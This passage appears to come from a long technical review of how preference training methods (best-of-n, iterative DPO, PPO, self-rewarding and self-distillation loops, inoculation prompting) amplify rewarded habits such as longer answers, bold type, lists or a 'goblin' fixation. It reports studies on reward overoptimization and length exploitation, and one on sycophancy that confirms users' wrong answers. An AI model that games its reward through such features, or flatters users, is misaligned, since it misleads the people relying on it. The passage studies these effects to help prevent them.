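Best-of-n also compounds if the developer fine-tunes the model on the winners. As shown earlier, one round with 16 samples raises the frequency of a word with a gap of 0.5 only from 2% to about 4%. But if the new model reproduces the winners exactly, each of its answers is equivalent to the best of 16 from the original model, and the best of 16 new answers is equivalent to the best of 256. In general, k rounds of best-of-n are equivalent to one round of best-of-nᵏ. If quality is Gaussian, the word would appear in about 10% of answers after three rounds and 17% after five. Five rounds require only 80 samples per prompt but are equivalent to choosing the best of about a million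 answers from the original model.

Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues analyze a softer kind of selection in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (2024). A curator picks one of K outputs with probability proportional to exp(r), where r is the output's reward. This extends the Bradley-Terry formula to more than two options. The next model learns only from the picks. No output can become more than K times as probable in one round. As K grows, the result of t rounds approaches that of RLHF with β = 1/t, even though the model never receives a reward or a rejected example.

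The average of exp(r), where r is the reward, provably rises in every round by at least an amount proportional to the variance of exp(r). This continues until the variance vanishes and only the outputs with the highest reward remain, in their original proportions to one another. If including a word adds a fixed bonus to any output's reward, all the remaining outputs contain that word, and the size of the bonus affects only how fast the word takes over. The proof assumes that each new model can reproduce the selected data exactly.

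Their experiments used an image generator trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. When the reward was a classifier's probability that an image showed an airplane, the generator collapsed to airplanes within ten rounds. In a second experiment, the reward was the classifier's confidence in whichever class it chose. This reward wasn't designed to favor any class, but the class proportions grew increasingly uneven because the classifier is more confident about some classes than others.

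### Longer answers in every round

The best round-by-round figures for language models concern length. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) had Llama 2 70B judge its own answers. After supervised fine-tuning, the model wrote four answers to each prompt and scored them on a five-point scale. The highest- and lowest-scoring answers became a DPO pair, and the resulting model repeated the process. Over two rounds of DPO, the average answer length on AlpacaEval prompts grew from 1,092 to 1,552 and then to 2,552, or 2.3 times the starting length.

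The model's win rate against GPT-4 Turbo, as judged by GPT-4, rose from 9.9% to 20.4% over the same two rounds. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that longer answers may have contributed to the increase. The model also became a slightly better judge, agreeing with human rankings on 81.7% of pairs, up from 78.7%. So a judge can become more accurate overall while its choices keep making answers longer.

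Answers can also grow longer when a separate model judges them. In *Iterative Length-Regularized Direct Preference Optimization*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024) used a fixed reward model to train a 7-billion-parameter model, first on existing answers and then for two rounds on pairs of its own answers. Each round started from the latest checkpoint, which also served as the reference. By the third round, the model's average answer length was about 5,600, four times that of the original model and nearly three times that of GPT-4. Many answers contained meaningless repetition. The model won 57.6% of comparisons with GPT-4, but only 45.5% after a statistical correction for length.

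Further passes over the first round's data brought no significant gains, so most of the improvement in win rate came from fresh samples. But length may have accounted for a large share of the reward in both studies, so they are better evidence that a rewarded feature keeps growing over rounds than that a tiny reward is enough to start the growth.

Some loops use no outside judgments. *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* (2024) starts from a model already trained with DPO and labels its new answers with the reward implied by that training, β · log(π/π_ref). This reward preserves any advantage the first round gave a feature, so later rounds can keep rewarding the feature without new human choices. The paper describes a correction for length as critical to the method.

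*Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) analyzes an even more closed loop, in which the reward is the answer's log probability under the current model. This is like the preference for typical text with α = 1, so each round raises every probability to the power 1 + 1/β. Even at β = 1, an answer that starts twice as probable as another becomes 4 times as probable after one round, 16 times after two and 256 after three. The model's common habits would spread in such a loop even if no rater had ever preferred them.

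### When the model is its own teacher

On-policy self-distillation, a more recent method, has no explicit reward. The model answers a question as the student, and a copy of it acts as the teacher. The teacher's prompt also contains a correct answer, often one that the student wrote earlier. Training moves the student's probability for each token toward the teacher's.

Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville (2026), in *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity*, derive the best policy for this method with a KL penalty:

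π*(y|x) ∝ π₀(y|x) · exp( E[ ln( π₀(y|x, d) / π₀(y|x) ) ] / (1 + β) )

Here π₀ is the original model, d is the demonstration in the teacher's prompt, and E is the average over demonstrations. An answer gains probability if the demonstrations make the teacher more likely to generate it.

Suppose that a teacher model uses two correct methods of solving a problem at a ratio of 2 to 1, and that seeing a demonstration of either method quadruples its odds of using that method. Two-thirds of the demonstrations use the more common method. At β = 0, the best policy then uses the methods at 3.2 to 1. If that policy becomes the new teacher and supplies the new demonstrations, the ratio rises to 6.5 to 1, and another round raises it to 18 to 1. Under ordinary RLHF with equal rewards for both methods, the best policy would still use them at 2 to 1.

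The researchers compared self-distillation with GRPO on multiple-choice science questions in four subjects. The table shows the average accuracy of single answers and the share of questions for which at least one of 16 answers was correct.

| Model and method | Single answers | At least one of 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, GRPO | 71.9% | 83.6% |
| Qwen3-8B, self-distillation | 72.7% | 78.7% |
| Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, GRPO | 62.0% | 84.0% |
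| Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, self-distillation | 69.1% | 75.5% |

Extra attempts helped much less with self-distillation than with GRPO. But part of GRPO's advantage with 16 attempts may be luck, because a model that varies its guesses on a multiple-choice question will often pick the right option.

A path-finding task is harder to solve by guessing. Each graph had several valid routes, some shorter than others, and the self-distilled models explored the fewest kinds of route. They failed completely on a harder test that required routes they had neglected. Giving the teacher varied demonstrations from other models did not restore the variety of routes.

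The theory assumes a fixed teacher, but the teachers in the experiments were running averages of the student. Nicolicioiu and colleagues expect a changing teacher to add further bias toward common answers. They measured solution strategies, not words or formats, but the same reasoning would apply to any feature that the teacher tends to copy from its demonstrations.

### Passing a habit on to a successor

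Developers can also pass a habit to a new model by fine-tuning it on an older model's rollouts, as OpenAI suspects happened with the goblins. OpenAI warns that using these rollouts as preference data carries the same risk.

Suppose that 30% of a successor model's fine-tuning examples come from a model that uses a certain word in 75% of its answers, and that 2% of the other examples contain the word. A successor that matches this mixture will use the word in 24% of its answers before preference optimization begins. If this successor becomes the reference model, the KL penalty discourages removing the word. At β = 0.1, a reward that doesn't depend on the word leaves its rate at 24%. Bringing the rate back to 2% requires lowering the reward by 0.27 for each answer that contains the word.

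### Collapse without selection

A model can also deteriorate when it learns from its own outputs without anyone selecting them. Shumailov and colleagues described this "model collapse" in 2024. *Break Step* (Liu and Han, 2026) reports that Shumailov's team observed repeated phrases within ten generations, and that theorists attribute the decline to errors that accumulate as each model learns from a limited sample of the previous one's text.

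Sampling error alone tends to eliminate rare words. A word that appears in one text per thousand has a 12% chance of being absent from a sample of 2,100 texts. In a simple model where each generation copies the word frequencies in its sample, a word that starts in 2% of texts has a 98% chance of eventually disappearing and a 2% chance of spreading to every text. But under selection, with a steady reward gap like the one in the earlier example, the same word would almost certainly spread.

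Liu and Han found that an accidental bias can have the same effect as a reward if it recurs in every round. The software they used picks each token by combining the model's probabilities with random numbers. When a batch shares one random seed, every text gets the same numbers, which favor the same words at the same positions. Fine-tuning on these texts makes those words more probable, and reusing the seed in the next round favors them again.

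When a 1.6-billion-parameter model was trained on its own outputs for three generations with the same seed throughout, the fraction of distinct four-word sequences fell from 0.98 to 0.15. The fraction was still 0.95 when each generation used a new seed shared by all its texts, and it stayed above 0.99 when each text had its own seed. Switching the collapsed model to separate seeds restored most of the variety, but 46% of texts still opened with the dominant phrase, so training had changed the weights to favor it.

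Some features become more common even without a reward or a repeated accident. In *Self-Training Doesn't Flatten Language*, Liu (2026) trained GPT-2 on its own text for ten rounds. Connecting words such as "however" became 126% more frequent, hedges 44% and em dashes 29%, while question marks fell by 92%. Liu attributes the pattern mainly to grammar, because constructions that need more nesting tended to decline faster across five small models.

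The sampling settings may also have contributed. Liu sampled at a temperature of 0.9, which raises token probabilities to the power 1.11 before rescaling them. If each model reproduced its samples exactly, ten rounds would raise the original probabilities to the power 2.9. But the link between grammar and decline also held with other sampling settings, so temperature cannot be the whole explanation. A model may therefore use more em dashes after several rounds even if raters did not prefer them.

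### Adding human data

Fresh human data can limit compounding because it pulls a feature back toward its frequency in human writing. Suppose that after every round of selection, the developer mixes the selected answers with human-written ones and trains the next model on the mixture. The word appears in 2% of the human answers, and selection multiplies its odds by 2.7. If nothing else affects the word, it settles at these levels:

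| Share of human data | Long-run prevalence of the word |
|---|---|
| 0% | 100% |
| 10% | 85% |
| 50% | 24% |
| 75% | 4% |
| 90% | 2.4% |

The word stays rare only if human data makes up more than about 63% of the mixture, and a larger reward gap raises that threshold. With a gap of 0.5 at β = 0.1, the word would reach 11% even with 90% human data.

Ferbach and colleagues prove that, for any reward, the KL divergence from the reference data stays bounded if selected samples make up less than 1/K of the training data, where K is the number of options the curator sees. With four options and 20% selected samples, for example, no output can become more than four times as probable as at the start, so a word that starts at 2% can never exceed 8%. In their image experiment, a mixture with one-third selected samples kept the ten classes roughly equal, while the average reward still rose before leveling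 off.

Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, added another feedback loop, in which users gradually come to like what the model shows them. When users initially preferred airplanes, the share of airplanes in the image generator's output rose from about 10% to more than 95% in 20 rounds. The classes stayed nearly equal when 90% of the training data was real, whichever class users preferred at first, but when only 50% was real, four of the less-favored classes ended at 6% to 8% each instead of 10%.

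The initial preference in this experiment was strong, so the experiment does not show how a slight preference compounds. A model that followed the selection rule exactly would have produced 94% airplanes after one round. The experiment also found that real data had a stabilizing effect, but this does not follow from the paper's theorem, because with these settings the theorem guarantees a single stable outcome only if selected samples make up less than one part in ten billion of the training data.

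Real data does not protect against every kind of selection. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) found that a limited amount of real data did not counteract curators who deliberately chose misleading samples. Skobelev and colleagues used human answers to bring language models closer to human diversity, but they did not test this in a loop that keeps selecting for a reward. Human text also helps only if its writers have not picked up the rewarded habit from a model.

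### Filtering and changing the reward

Filtering a known feature out of the training data counteracts the reward for it. A filter that removes 90% of the answers containing a word divides the word's odds by ten, which cancels a reward gap of 0.23 per round at β = 0.1. But the developer has to know which feature to filter. Liu and Han used a general quality filter that discarded half of the texts in every generation, and a single phrase still took over.

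Changing the reward model between rounds can reduce the amplification if its errors change too. Suppose the reward model gives a word a bonus or a penalty of 0.1 at random in each round. After five rounds at β = 0.1, the word's log odds will typically have risen or fallen by about 2.2, compared with a rise of 5 under a constant bonus. Retraining the reward model on the policy's latest answers gives raters a chance to correct its errors, but it does not make those errors random.

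Liu and colleagues changed the reward more directly by adding a length penalty to the DPO loss from the second round on. When the chosen answer is longer than the rejected one, the penalty attributes part of the preference to the extra length, so the policy learns less from the pair. Average length stayed near 2,000 over three rounds, and the length-corrected win rate reached 50.5%, five points higher than without the penalty. This is good evidence that a targeted correction can stop a known feature from growing.

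Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, warn that retraining the reward model can reinforce its errors. The policy finds answers that the reward model overrates, and these come to dominate the data used to retrain it. In their small simulations, this happened mainly when the reward model was too simple to represent what people wanted. They propose adjusting each answer's score according to how training on that answer would change the reward model. To test this, they fine-tuned a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on the best of eight answers over 500 iterations, and a separate model compared its answers with those from standard training. Excluding ties, the adjusted version won 63.2% of comparisons when the adjustment could use the true preferences, but only 54.6% when it had to estimate them from the reward model's latest changes.

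*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) reports more favorable results for retraining. In simulations that used a second reward model as the ground truth, overoptimization decreased each round as the retrained reward models improved, though the gains began to level off after three rounds. Restarting each round from the original policy was the most robust method, but it made optimization less flexible. If the original policy is also the reference, restarting also discards the increase in a feature's odds from earlier rounds.

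## Why does a feature rewarded on some prompts appear on others?

Training changes one set of weights, which the model uses for every prompt. Rewarding a word under only one system prompt (the instructions that come before a conversation) can therefore make that word more common under all system prompts, even if the developer doesn't reuse the model's answers as training data.

### A constant shift in log odds

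If training raised a word's log odds by 1 nat on every prompt, it would multiply the word's odds by 2.7 on each one. On prompts where the word appeared in 0.1% of answers, it would then appear in 0.27%, and on prompts where it appeared in 10%, it would appear in 23%. Wherever the word is rare, its prevalence would grow by nearly the same factor.

This would explain why mentions of goblins grew by nearly the same relative proportion with and without ChatGPT's Nerdy prompt, but it is an inference that OpenAI did not test. A test could compare prompts on which a word's initial prevalence differs. A constant shift of 1 nat should multiply the word's prevalence by 2.7 where it is very rare, by 2.3 where it starts at 10%, and by 1.07 where it starts at 90%.

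A similar shift on different prompts is plausible because the network's last layer computes logits by combining the hidden state with token vectors that are the same for every prompt. Hidden states on different prompts have much in common, so changing the vector for "goblin" to raise its logit under one prompt will usually raise it under others. Training can also move the hidden states in the same direction on every prompt, as in the collapsed DPO models described earlier.

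The size of the shift can differ between prompts. Suppose a word's log odds are the sum of a term shared by all prompts and an extra term for the Nerdy prompt. If training under the Nerdy prompt raises both terms equally, the log odds rise half as much on other prompts, so a hundredfold increase in the odds under the Nerdy prompt comes with a tenfold increase elsewhere. If the word's use grew by the same factor with and without the Nerdy prompt, as in ChatGPT, nearly all of the change would be in the shared term.

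A KL penalty does little to stop a rare word from spreading. Raising the word's frequency from 0.1% to 0.27% adds only 0.001 nats of divergence on the affected prompts, compared with 0.07 nats for a rise from 10% to 23%.

### A controlled goblin experiment

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (*The Persona Hierarchy Model*, 2026) used supervised fine-tuning, not a reward, to teach small models to mention goblins under one system prompt, then counted the mentions under others. Every training answer contained the word "goblin", and each run paired the same answers with a different one of 15 system prompts.

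Goblin mentions spread widely to other prompts when the training prompt was "You are a helpful assistant". Qwen3-4B mentioned goblins in 56.0% of its answers under the training prompt and in an average of 39.4% under the others. For Llama-3.1-8B, the figures were 60.1% and 50.5%. The other prompts included a noir detective, a Python programmer, and an instruction, modeled on the one in Codex, never to talk about goblins unless they were relevant.

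When the training prompt was the opening sentence of OpenAI's own Nerdy prompt, goblins appeared mostly under that prompt. Their prevalence was 61.9 percentage points higher there than under other prompts. In another set of runs, averaged over three training prompts, goblins appeared in 63.8% of answers under the training prompt and in 0.4% under the others.

Zhao and colleagues argue that a model has a default persona, the helpful assistant it plays when it has no system prompt, and that this persona influences its behavior under every other prompt. If so, training that changes the default persona should affect behavior under other prompts, while training under a prompt that calls up a very different character should not. To measure how far each system prompt moves the model from its default, they averaged the model's hidden states over 10,000 web texts, with and without the prompt. The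 larger this shift was before training, the more the trained behavior stayed limited to the prompt used in training. The correlation was 0.72 for Qwen and 0.59 for Llama, averaged over goblins and three other behaviors.

Another experiment ran the trained models with some internal states restored to those of the original model. In models whose goblin mentions had not spread to other prompts, restoring the states at the system prompt removed many of the mentions. In the model that had learned the habit as a helpful assistant, the states that mattered were at the tokens that open the assistant's turn, which are the same in every conversation. These results are consistent with a term shared across prompts and a prompt-specific one.

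Earlier training can change how far a habit spreads. Zhao and colleagues first trained a model to mention goblins when it had no system prompt, then continued the same training under another prompt. Goblins then appeared in 72.8% of answers under the second training prompt and 68.0% under other prompts. Much of the spread to other prompts was left over from the first stage, which alone had produced a rate of 46.4% there. ChatGPT also went through many stages of training, which might help explain why its goblin habit spread while the one in the one-stage experiment did not.

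Percentages can make a habit look more confined to the training prompt than it is. If the original model mentioned goblins in one answer in 100,000, a rate of 0.4% under the other prompts is a 400-fold increase, and the log odds of a mention rose about half as much under those prompts as under the training prompt. If the original rate was one in 1,000, the log odds rose only about a fifth as much. A model that mentions goblins in 0.4% of its answers seems nearly unaffected in a test of 500 answers, but at ChatGPT's scale the word would constantly appear in answers to users.

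A cleaner test of the persona explanation left goblin training out of the first stage and instead taught the model to respond to web text under the nerdy prompt as it would without a system prompt. This removed 94% of the distance between its hidden states in the two conditions, but the gap in goblin mentions after later training fell only from 61.9 points to 51.3. The gap in sycophancy (confirming a user's wrong answer to a math problem) fell from 26.0 points to 5.6. Closeness to the default persona therefore explains the spread of sycophancy better than the spread of goblin mentions.

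The effect of a penalty can also spread to prompts where it wasn't applied. Zhao and colleagues repeated the helpful-assistant run with a KL penalty that compared the trained and original models only on answers without a system prompt. Qwen still mentioned goblins in 61.0% of answers under the training prompt, but the average under other prompts fell from 39.4% to 4.5%.

### Styles that spread to other tasks

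A feature can also spread from one kind of task to another. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on grade-school math problems with solutions written in Spanish and in all capitals. The model then used both features in ordinary chat, although the training data contained no chats. When half of the solutions were in Spanish and half in French, it chatted in Spanish about 60% of the time and in French about 40%.

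*Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (O'Brien, Young and colleagues, 2026) reports the same kind of spread in a much larger model, with 120 billion parameters. The researchers rewrote risky financial, medical and sports advice in German, Shakespearean English, capitals or poetic prose and fine-tuned the model on each version. All four styles appeared to some degree in answers to unrelated questions, even when the training examples had a system prompt that was absent from the tests.

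If features rewarded on some prompts spread to others, a model's writing could become more uniform across genres. *Narrative Flattening* (2026) compared how people and models continue stories from three domains. On a statistical measure of distance between writing styles, the largest difference between domains was 0.61 for people and 0.01 for a model after reinforcement learning. This could happen because a single style spread across domains or because training favored the same style in each domain separately.

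### Asking for the feature during training

Tan and colleagues introduced a way to limit the spread called inoculation prompting. The developer adds a system prompt to the training examples that asks for the unwanted feature, then removes the prompt when people use the model. After training on the capitalized Spanish solutions with the prompt "You always speak in Spanish", GPT-4.1 almost never used Spanish in later chats but still often wrote in capitals. A prompt asking for capitals had the reverse effect.

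The researchers suggest that the prompt makes the feature less surprising, so training puts less pressure on the model to change in general. Log odds show how this could work. In supervised fine-tuning on answers that all contain a word, the training pressure on the word's log odds is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the word's current probability. Raising that probability from 0.1% to 99% takes a shift of 11.5 nats. If a prompt has already raised it to 90%, reaching 99% takes only 2.4 nats. If that smaller shift carried over in full to answers without the prompt, the word would go from 0.1% to 1.1% of them instead of 99%.

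The prompt's meaning to the model also matters. Tan and colleagues taught a smaller model that an assistant called Bob speaks Spanish and one called Alice writes in capitals. They then fine-tuned it on capitalized Spanish text. The prompt "You are Bob" worked about as well as an explicit request for Spanish, but "You are Alice" worked less well than a request for capitals.

*Don't Inoculate Everything* (Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues, 2026) measures how well the method works for three unwanted features of style and manner. Each was part of every training answer, along with a different feature the researchers wanted to keep. The table shows average scores from 0 to 100 under the prompt "You are a helpful assistant". The last column is for models trained on similar answers without the unwanted feature.

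| Unwanted feature | Before training | Ordinary fine-tuning | Inoculation prompting | Feature absent from data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All capitals | 4.9 | 90.5 | 9.1 | 4.6 |
| Poetic style | 7.1 | 71.6 | 20.2 | 19.6 |
| Sycophancy | 27.8 | 72.3 | 56.5 | 20.9 |

Inoculation almost eliminated the excess capitals and poetic style, but removed only about 30% of the excess sycophancy. It also sometimes weakened the feature the model was supposed to learn. In the poetic data, that feature was stating how confident it was, and the model's score for doing so fell from 85.2 to 71.3.

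The unwanted feature also appeared under other prompts. When 5% of the training answers lacked it, the score for capitals was 11.5 under the helpful-assistant prompt but averaged 31.1 across six other kinds of prompt that did not ask for capitals. Dymkiewicz and colleagues reduced that average to 5.2 by repeating the clean answers until they made up a quarter of the training data and pairing them with varied prompts that did not ask for the feature. The same change cut sycophancy under the helpful-assistant prompt from 47.1 to 22.9. Capitals then depended heavily on the wording of the inoculation prompt, scoring 90.6 under that prompt but only 14.0 when other prompts asked for them.

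Inoculation prompting may work partly because the model links a feature to the specific wording of the training prompt. Riché and Warncke (2026), in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, found that a fixed training prompt can keep a feature from appearing under other prompts, even if the training prompt is unrelated to the feature. In one experiment, an irrelevant prompt partly or fully suppressed features such as playfulness or answering in French. In another, where the features were answering in Spanish and writing in capitals, irrelevant prompts made the features spread more. Using many rephrasings of the inoculation prompt often restored the wanted feature but also tended to bring back the unwanted one. Each result came from a single training run, so some of the differences may be due to chance.

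*Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* reports that a prompt is more likely to bring back a suppressed behavior when it produces activations similar to those under the inoculation prompt. It also reports that similar wording only partly predicts whether the behavior returns.

### Rewards instead of examples

Nearly all of this evidence comes from supervised fine-tuning, while the goblins came from a reward. In the closest experiment with rewards, O'Brien and colleagues used GRPO to reward a model for giving risky advice and for obeying formatting requests, such as putting a title in double angle brackets. The model got better at following the formatting requests, and did about equally well with and without the system prompt used in training. But the user had asked for these formats, so the experiment shows that a skill spread between system prompts,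 which is weaker evidence about a habit that nobody requested.

Reinforcement learning may spread style less than fine-tuning does. *Thinking Leakage* (2026) studied models that can either answer directly or reason at length first. Training them to answer directly moved their internal states toward those of the reasoning mode. Fine-tuning on reasoning text in a style close to the models' own moved these states about twice as far as GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, did.

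GRPO and fine-tuning can also produce different kinds of side effects. *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (2026) gave models one trait at a time and measured changes in their other traits. Across 237 successful runs, the typical side effect was about a quarter as large as the intended change. The pattern of side effects from GRPO correlated with the pattern from fine-tuning at only 0.42, the lowest of any method compared. These results concern spread to other traits, not other prompts, but they are a reason not to assume that the rates from fine-tuning apply to rewards.

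Inoculation also works differently in reinforcement learning, where the prompt can lead the model to explore the behavior the developer wants to avoid. *Inoculation Adapters* (Riché, Tan and colleagues, 2026) lists this as a known drawback. In the simplified policy that Sinha and colleagues analyzed, a rewarded word's log odds rise fastest when half of the rollouts contain it, so a prompt that makes a rare word more common usually speeds up learning. If a word appears in 2% of rollouts without the prompt, the prompt would slow learning only by raising that share above 98%.

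## How do PPO, DPO and best-of-n compare in experiments?

In experiments, all three methods have made rewarded features more common. Best-of-n has usually had the smallest effect, and methods that sample fresh answers during training have often had a larger effect than DPO on a fixed dataset. But how strongly a developer optimizes seems to matter at least as much as the choice of method, and few experiments have separated the two effects.

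### Bold type and lists

In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025) tested best-of-n, two forms of DPO, and PPO with reward models that they had deliberately biased toward bold type and lists. To train the reward models, they took preference pairs from UltraFeedback, deleted those containing the format, and added a few pairs in which both answers had the same text but only the chosen one had the format. The table shows how often these models scored the formatted version higher in 200 test pairs per format.

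| Biased pairs in the training data | Bold version preferred | List version preferred |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.14% | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% | 88.0% | 77.5% |
| 0.70% bold and 1.40% lists together | 83.0% | 80.0% |

At most about 100 pairs turned near indifference to lists into a clear preference. They had so much influence because they were the only direct evidence about lists, and the list won every time. An ordinary dataset would dilute them. Suppose that in 3,500 of 70,000 pairs, only one response uses bold type, and that response wins half the time. Adding 500 pairs in which bold type always wins would raise its win rate to 56%, which gives a reward gap of 0.25. This gap is much smaller than the experiment suggests, but at β = 0.1 it would still multiply the odds of bold type by 12.

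Zhang and colleagues first used the reward models for best-of-n with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which already used bold type and lists often. With the reward model biased toward both formats, increasing n from 1 to 256 raised the share of answers with bold type from 42.8% to 51.9% and the share with lists from 57.1% to 64.4%. Both formats also became more common with the reward model trained without biased pairs, so the biased pairs cannot explain the whole increase.

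The starting model had gone through only supervised fine-tuning, and it used bold type in just 0.37% of its answers and lists in 27.0%. In offline DPO, this model wrote five answers to each of 60,000 prompts, and the best and worst answers to each prompt formed a preference pair. Iterative DPO split the same prompts into three rounds of 20,000, and each round sampled answers from the latest model and used that model as the new reference. PPO sampled new answers throughout training. All three methods used the reward model biased toward both bold type and lists.

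Bold type rose to 4.2% of answers under offline DPO, 22.7% under PPO and 26.9% under iterative DPO. Lists rose to 44.8%, 46.9% and 55.6%, respectively. After its first round, the iterative model used the formats about as often as the offline model trained on three times as many pairs. More pairs from the starting model therefore added little, and most of the further increase came in the later rounds. Those rounds used both fresh samples and a new reference policy, so it's unclear which caused the increase.

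The formula predicts that three rounds would triple the rise in log odds if each round reached the best policy with the same reward gap. Iterative DPO raised the log odds more than offline DPO did, but by less than three times as much. The rise for bold type was about 4.6 in iterative DPO and 2.5 in offline DPO, and the rise for lists was 1.2 and 0.8.

The comparison with PPO is harder to interpret, because PPO started with a KL coefficient of 0.01, while DPO used 0.1. PPO's higher format rates might come from sampling during training or from the weaker KL penalty. The methods that spread the formats most also raised the quality scores most. On AlpacaEval, the length-adjusted win rate rose from 10.2% to 21.4% under offline DPO, 28.8% under PPO and 33.1% under iterative DPO. This pattern would be expected if the methods differed mainly in how far they moved the model. The win rates also include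 some reward for the formats themselves, because AlpacaEval uses GPT-4 as its judge. In pairs that were otherwise identical, GPT-4 Turbo preferred the bold version 80% of the time and the plain one only 1%.

The choice of reward model can matter more than the choice of method. Zhang and colleagues list two models that other researchers trained from the same starting point, using reward models that were fit to more preference data. The PPO model used bold type in 7.9% of its answers and lists in 57.4%, while the iterative DPO model used bold type in 41.5% and lists in 48.7%. PPO produced more lists than iterative DPO in this pair but fewer in the other.

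*Alignment Tampering* (Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee, 2026) reports a more extreme result. A keyword that accompanied better answers went from appearing in 19% of answers to 100% under PPO and DPO, and to 60% under best-of-16.

### Length under PPO

Early RLHF papers often reported longer answers but treated them as a side effect of PPO. Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) asked in *A Long Way to Go* how much of PPO's reward gain came from length alone. They trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models on three datasets. Average answers grew from 100 to 230 tokens on WebGPT (general questions), from 203 to 257 on Stack (technical questions), and from 59 to 94 on RLCD (dialogue).

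They then grouped the answers into 20-token length ranges and compared rewards before and after training within each range. On WebGPT, reward rose by 0.82 overall but by only 0.02 among answers of similar length, so length accounted for about 98% of the gain, compared with 73% on RLCD and 47% on Stack. The WebGPT figure is uncertain because few answers from before and after training had similar lengths. In a run with three times the KL penalty, where the lengths overlapped more, length still accounted for 85%.

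Singhal and colleagues next replaced the learned reward model with a formula that rewarded only closeness to a target length. Language models acting as raters compared each PPO-trained model with its starting model. The table shows the trained models' win rates and those of a simpler method, which picks the longest of eight answers from the starting model.

| Dataset | PPO, learned reward | PPO, length-only reward | Longest of eight |
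|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 58% | 56% | 48% |
| Stack | 58% | 59% | 57% |
| RLCD | 63% | 64% | 52% |

Any preference the simulated raters have for long answers cannot fully explain the results. On WebGPT and RLCD, choosing the longest of eight answers produced longer answers on average than length-only PPO, but they won less often. Without the KL penalty, length-only PPO won only 53% and 51% of comparisons on these datasets. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the penalty discouraged repetition, so the policy had to write more descriptive answers to reach the target length.

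In this study, length had a correlation of 0.72 with the reward on WebGPT, so it accounted for about half of the variance in reward rather than a tiny share. The preference data favored longer answers only slightly, so much of the amplification had happened in the reward model before PPO began.

### Length under DPO

DPO can turn an even smaller difference in the data into much longer answers. In *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, Park, Ermon and colleagues (2024) used two datasets of human preferences, one for dialogue and one for summarization. In the dialogue dataset, chosen answers averaged 79.6 tokens and rejected ones 75.7. In the summarization dataset, the averages were 37.9 and 35.2. After DPO, a 2.8-billion-parameter model wrote answers about twice as long on average as those in the data. The answers were longest when β was smallest.

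In a dialogue run with β = 0.1, answers nearly doubled in length within the first tenth of a pass through the data. The win rate peaked at about the same time, while length and KL divergence kept growing. This is consistent with the policy learning an easy feature first, although GPT-4 judged the answers and may have favored longer ones.

Park and colleagues also found that DPO's implied reward had little or no correlation with length on answers from the dataset, but that length explained 30% to 46% of its variance on the trained model's own answers. A developer who checked the implied reward only on the training data would therefore miss most of its dependence on length.

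Part of the growth in length may come from the DPO loss itself. *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) gives a proof that DPO's optimization is sensitive to length and reports answers 10% to 40% shorter after a correction. Length also depends on how the preference pairs are labeled. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025), DPO produced answers about 200 characters longer when GPT-4o chose the winners than when the winner was always the larger model's answer.

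Stronger optimization can also shorten answers. *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) found that GRPO's answers to reasoning problems became shorter as β shrank, and some left out the reasoning entirely. The paper attributes this to how GRPO averages the loss within each answer, which favors brevity. A short answer could still earn the reward for being correct, so writing more gained little extra reward.

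### When more optimization makes answers worse

Overoptimization occurs when the measured reward keeps rising but the true quality of answers stops improving or falls. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) studied it in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, using a fixed "gold" reward model in place of people to label the data for a second, imperfect reward model. They found that the gold score followed different curves under reinforcement learning and best-of-n.

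DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, but it shows a similar pattern. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, trained models of three sizes to summarize Reddit posts. They compared DPO, IPO and SLiC, a related method whose loss becomes zero once the chosen answer is far enough ahead, at seven values of β. As KL divergence grew, the win rate rose and then fell. Runs with a weak penalty often peaked after only a quarter of the data. A curve from earlier work on RLHF fitted the results well:

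win rate ≈ d · (a − b · ln d),  where d = √KL

The constants a and b depend on the setup. If both are positive, the win rate peaks at ln d = a/b − 1. IPO generally stayed closer to the reference than DPO at the same β and was less prone to overoptimization. With the largest model, it overoptimized little or not at all.

Rafailov and colleagues also found that length predicted the implied reward of a model's answers better for smaller models and for models that had moved less far from the reference. They suggest that a policy with limited capacity or a limited KL budget relies more on simple features. If so, a strong KL penalty can reduce the total change while length still accounts for much of it.

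Training on fresh samples also affects the quality a policy reaches at a given KL divergence. In *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) used the same IPO loss to train offline on a fixed dataset and online on answers from the current policy. On four datasets, online training achieved higher win rates at the same KL divergence and a higher peak win rate. They pooled many settings for offline training but used a single untuned setting online, so poor tuning of the offline runs is unlikely to explain the gap.

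*Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (2025) proposes that offline methods waste their KL budget because they regularize the policy only on answers in the dataset. Online training can still do worse if it optimizes the reward model too far. In *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025), PPO severely overoptimized its reward model and lost to DPO. This is compatible with the result from Tang and colleagues, because a method can reach a higher peak than another and still end up worse if training continues past that peak.

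### Agreement and opinions

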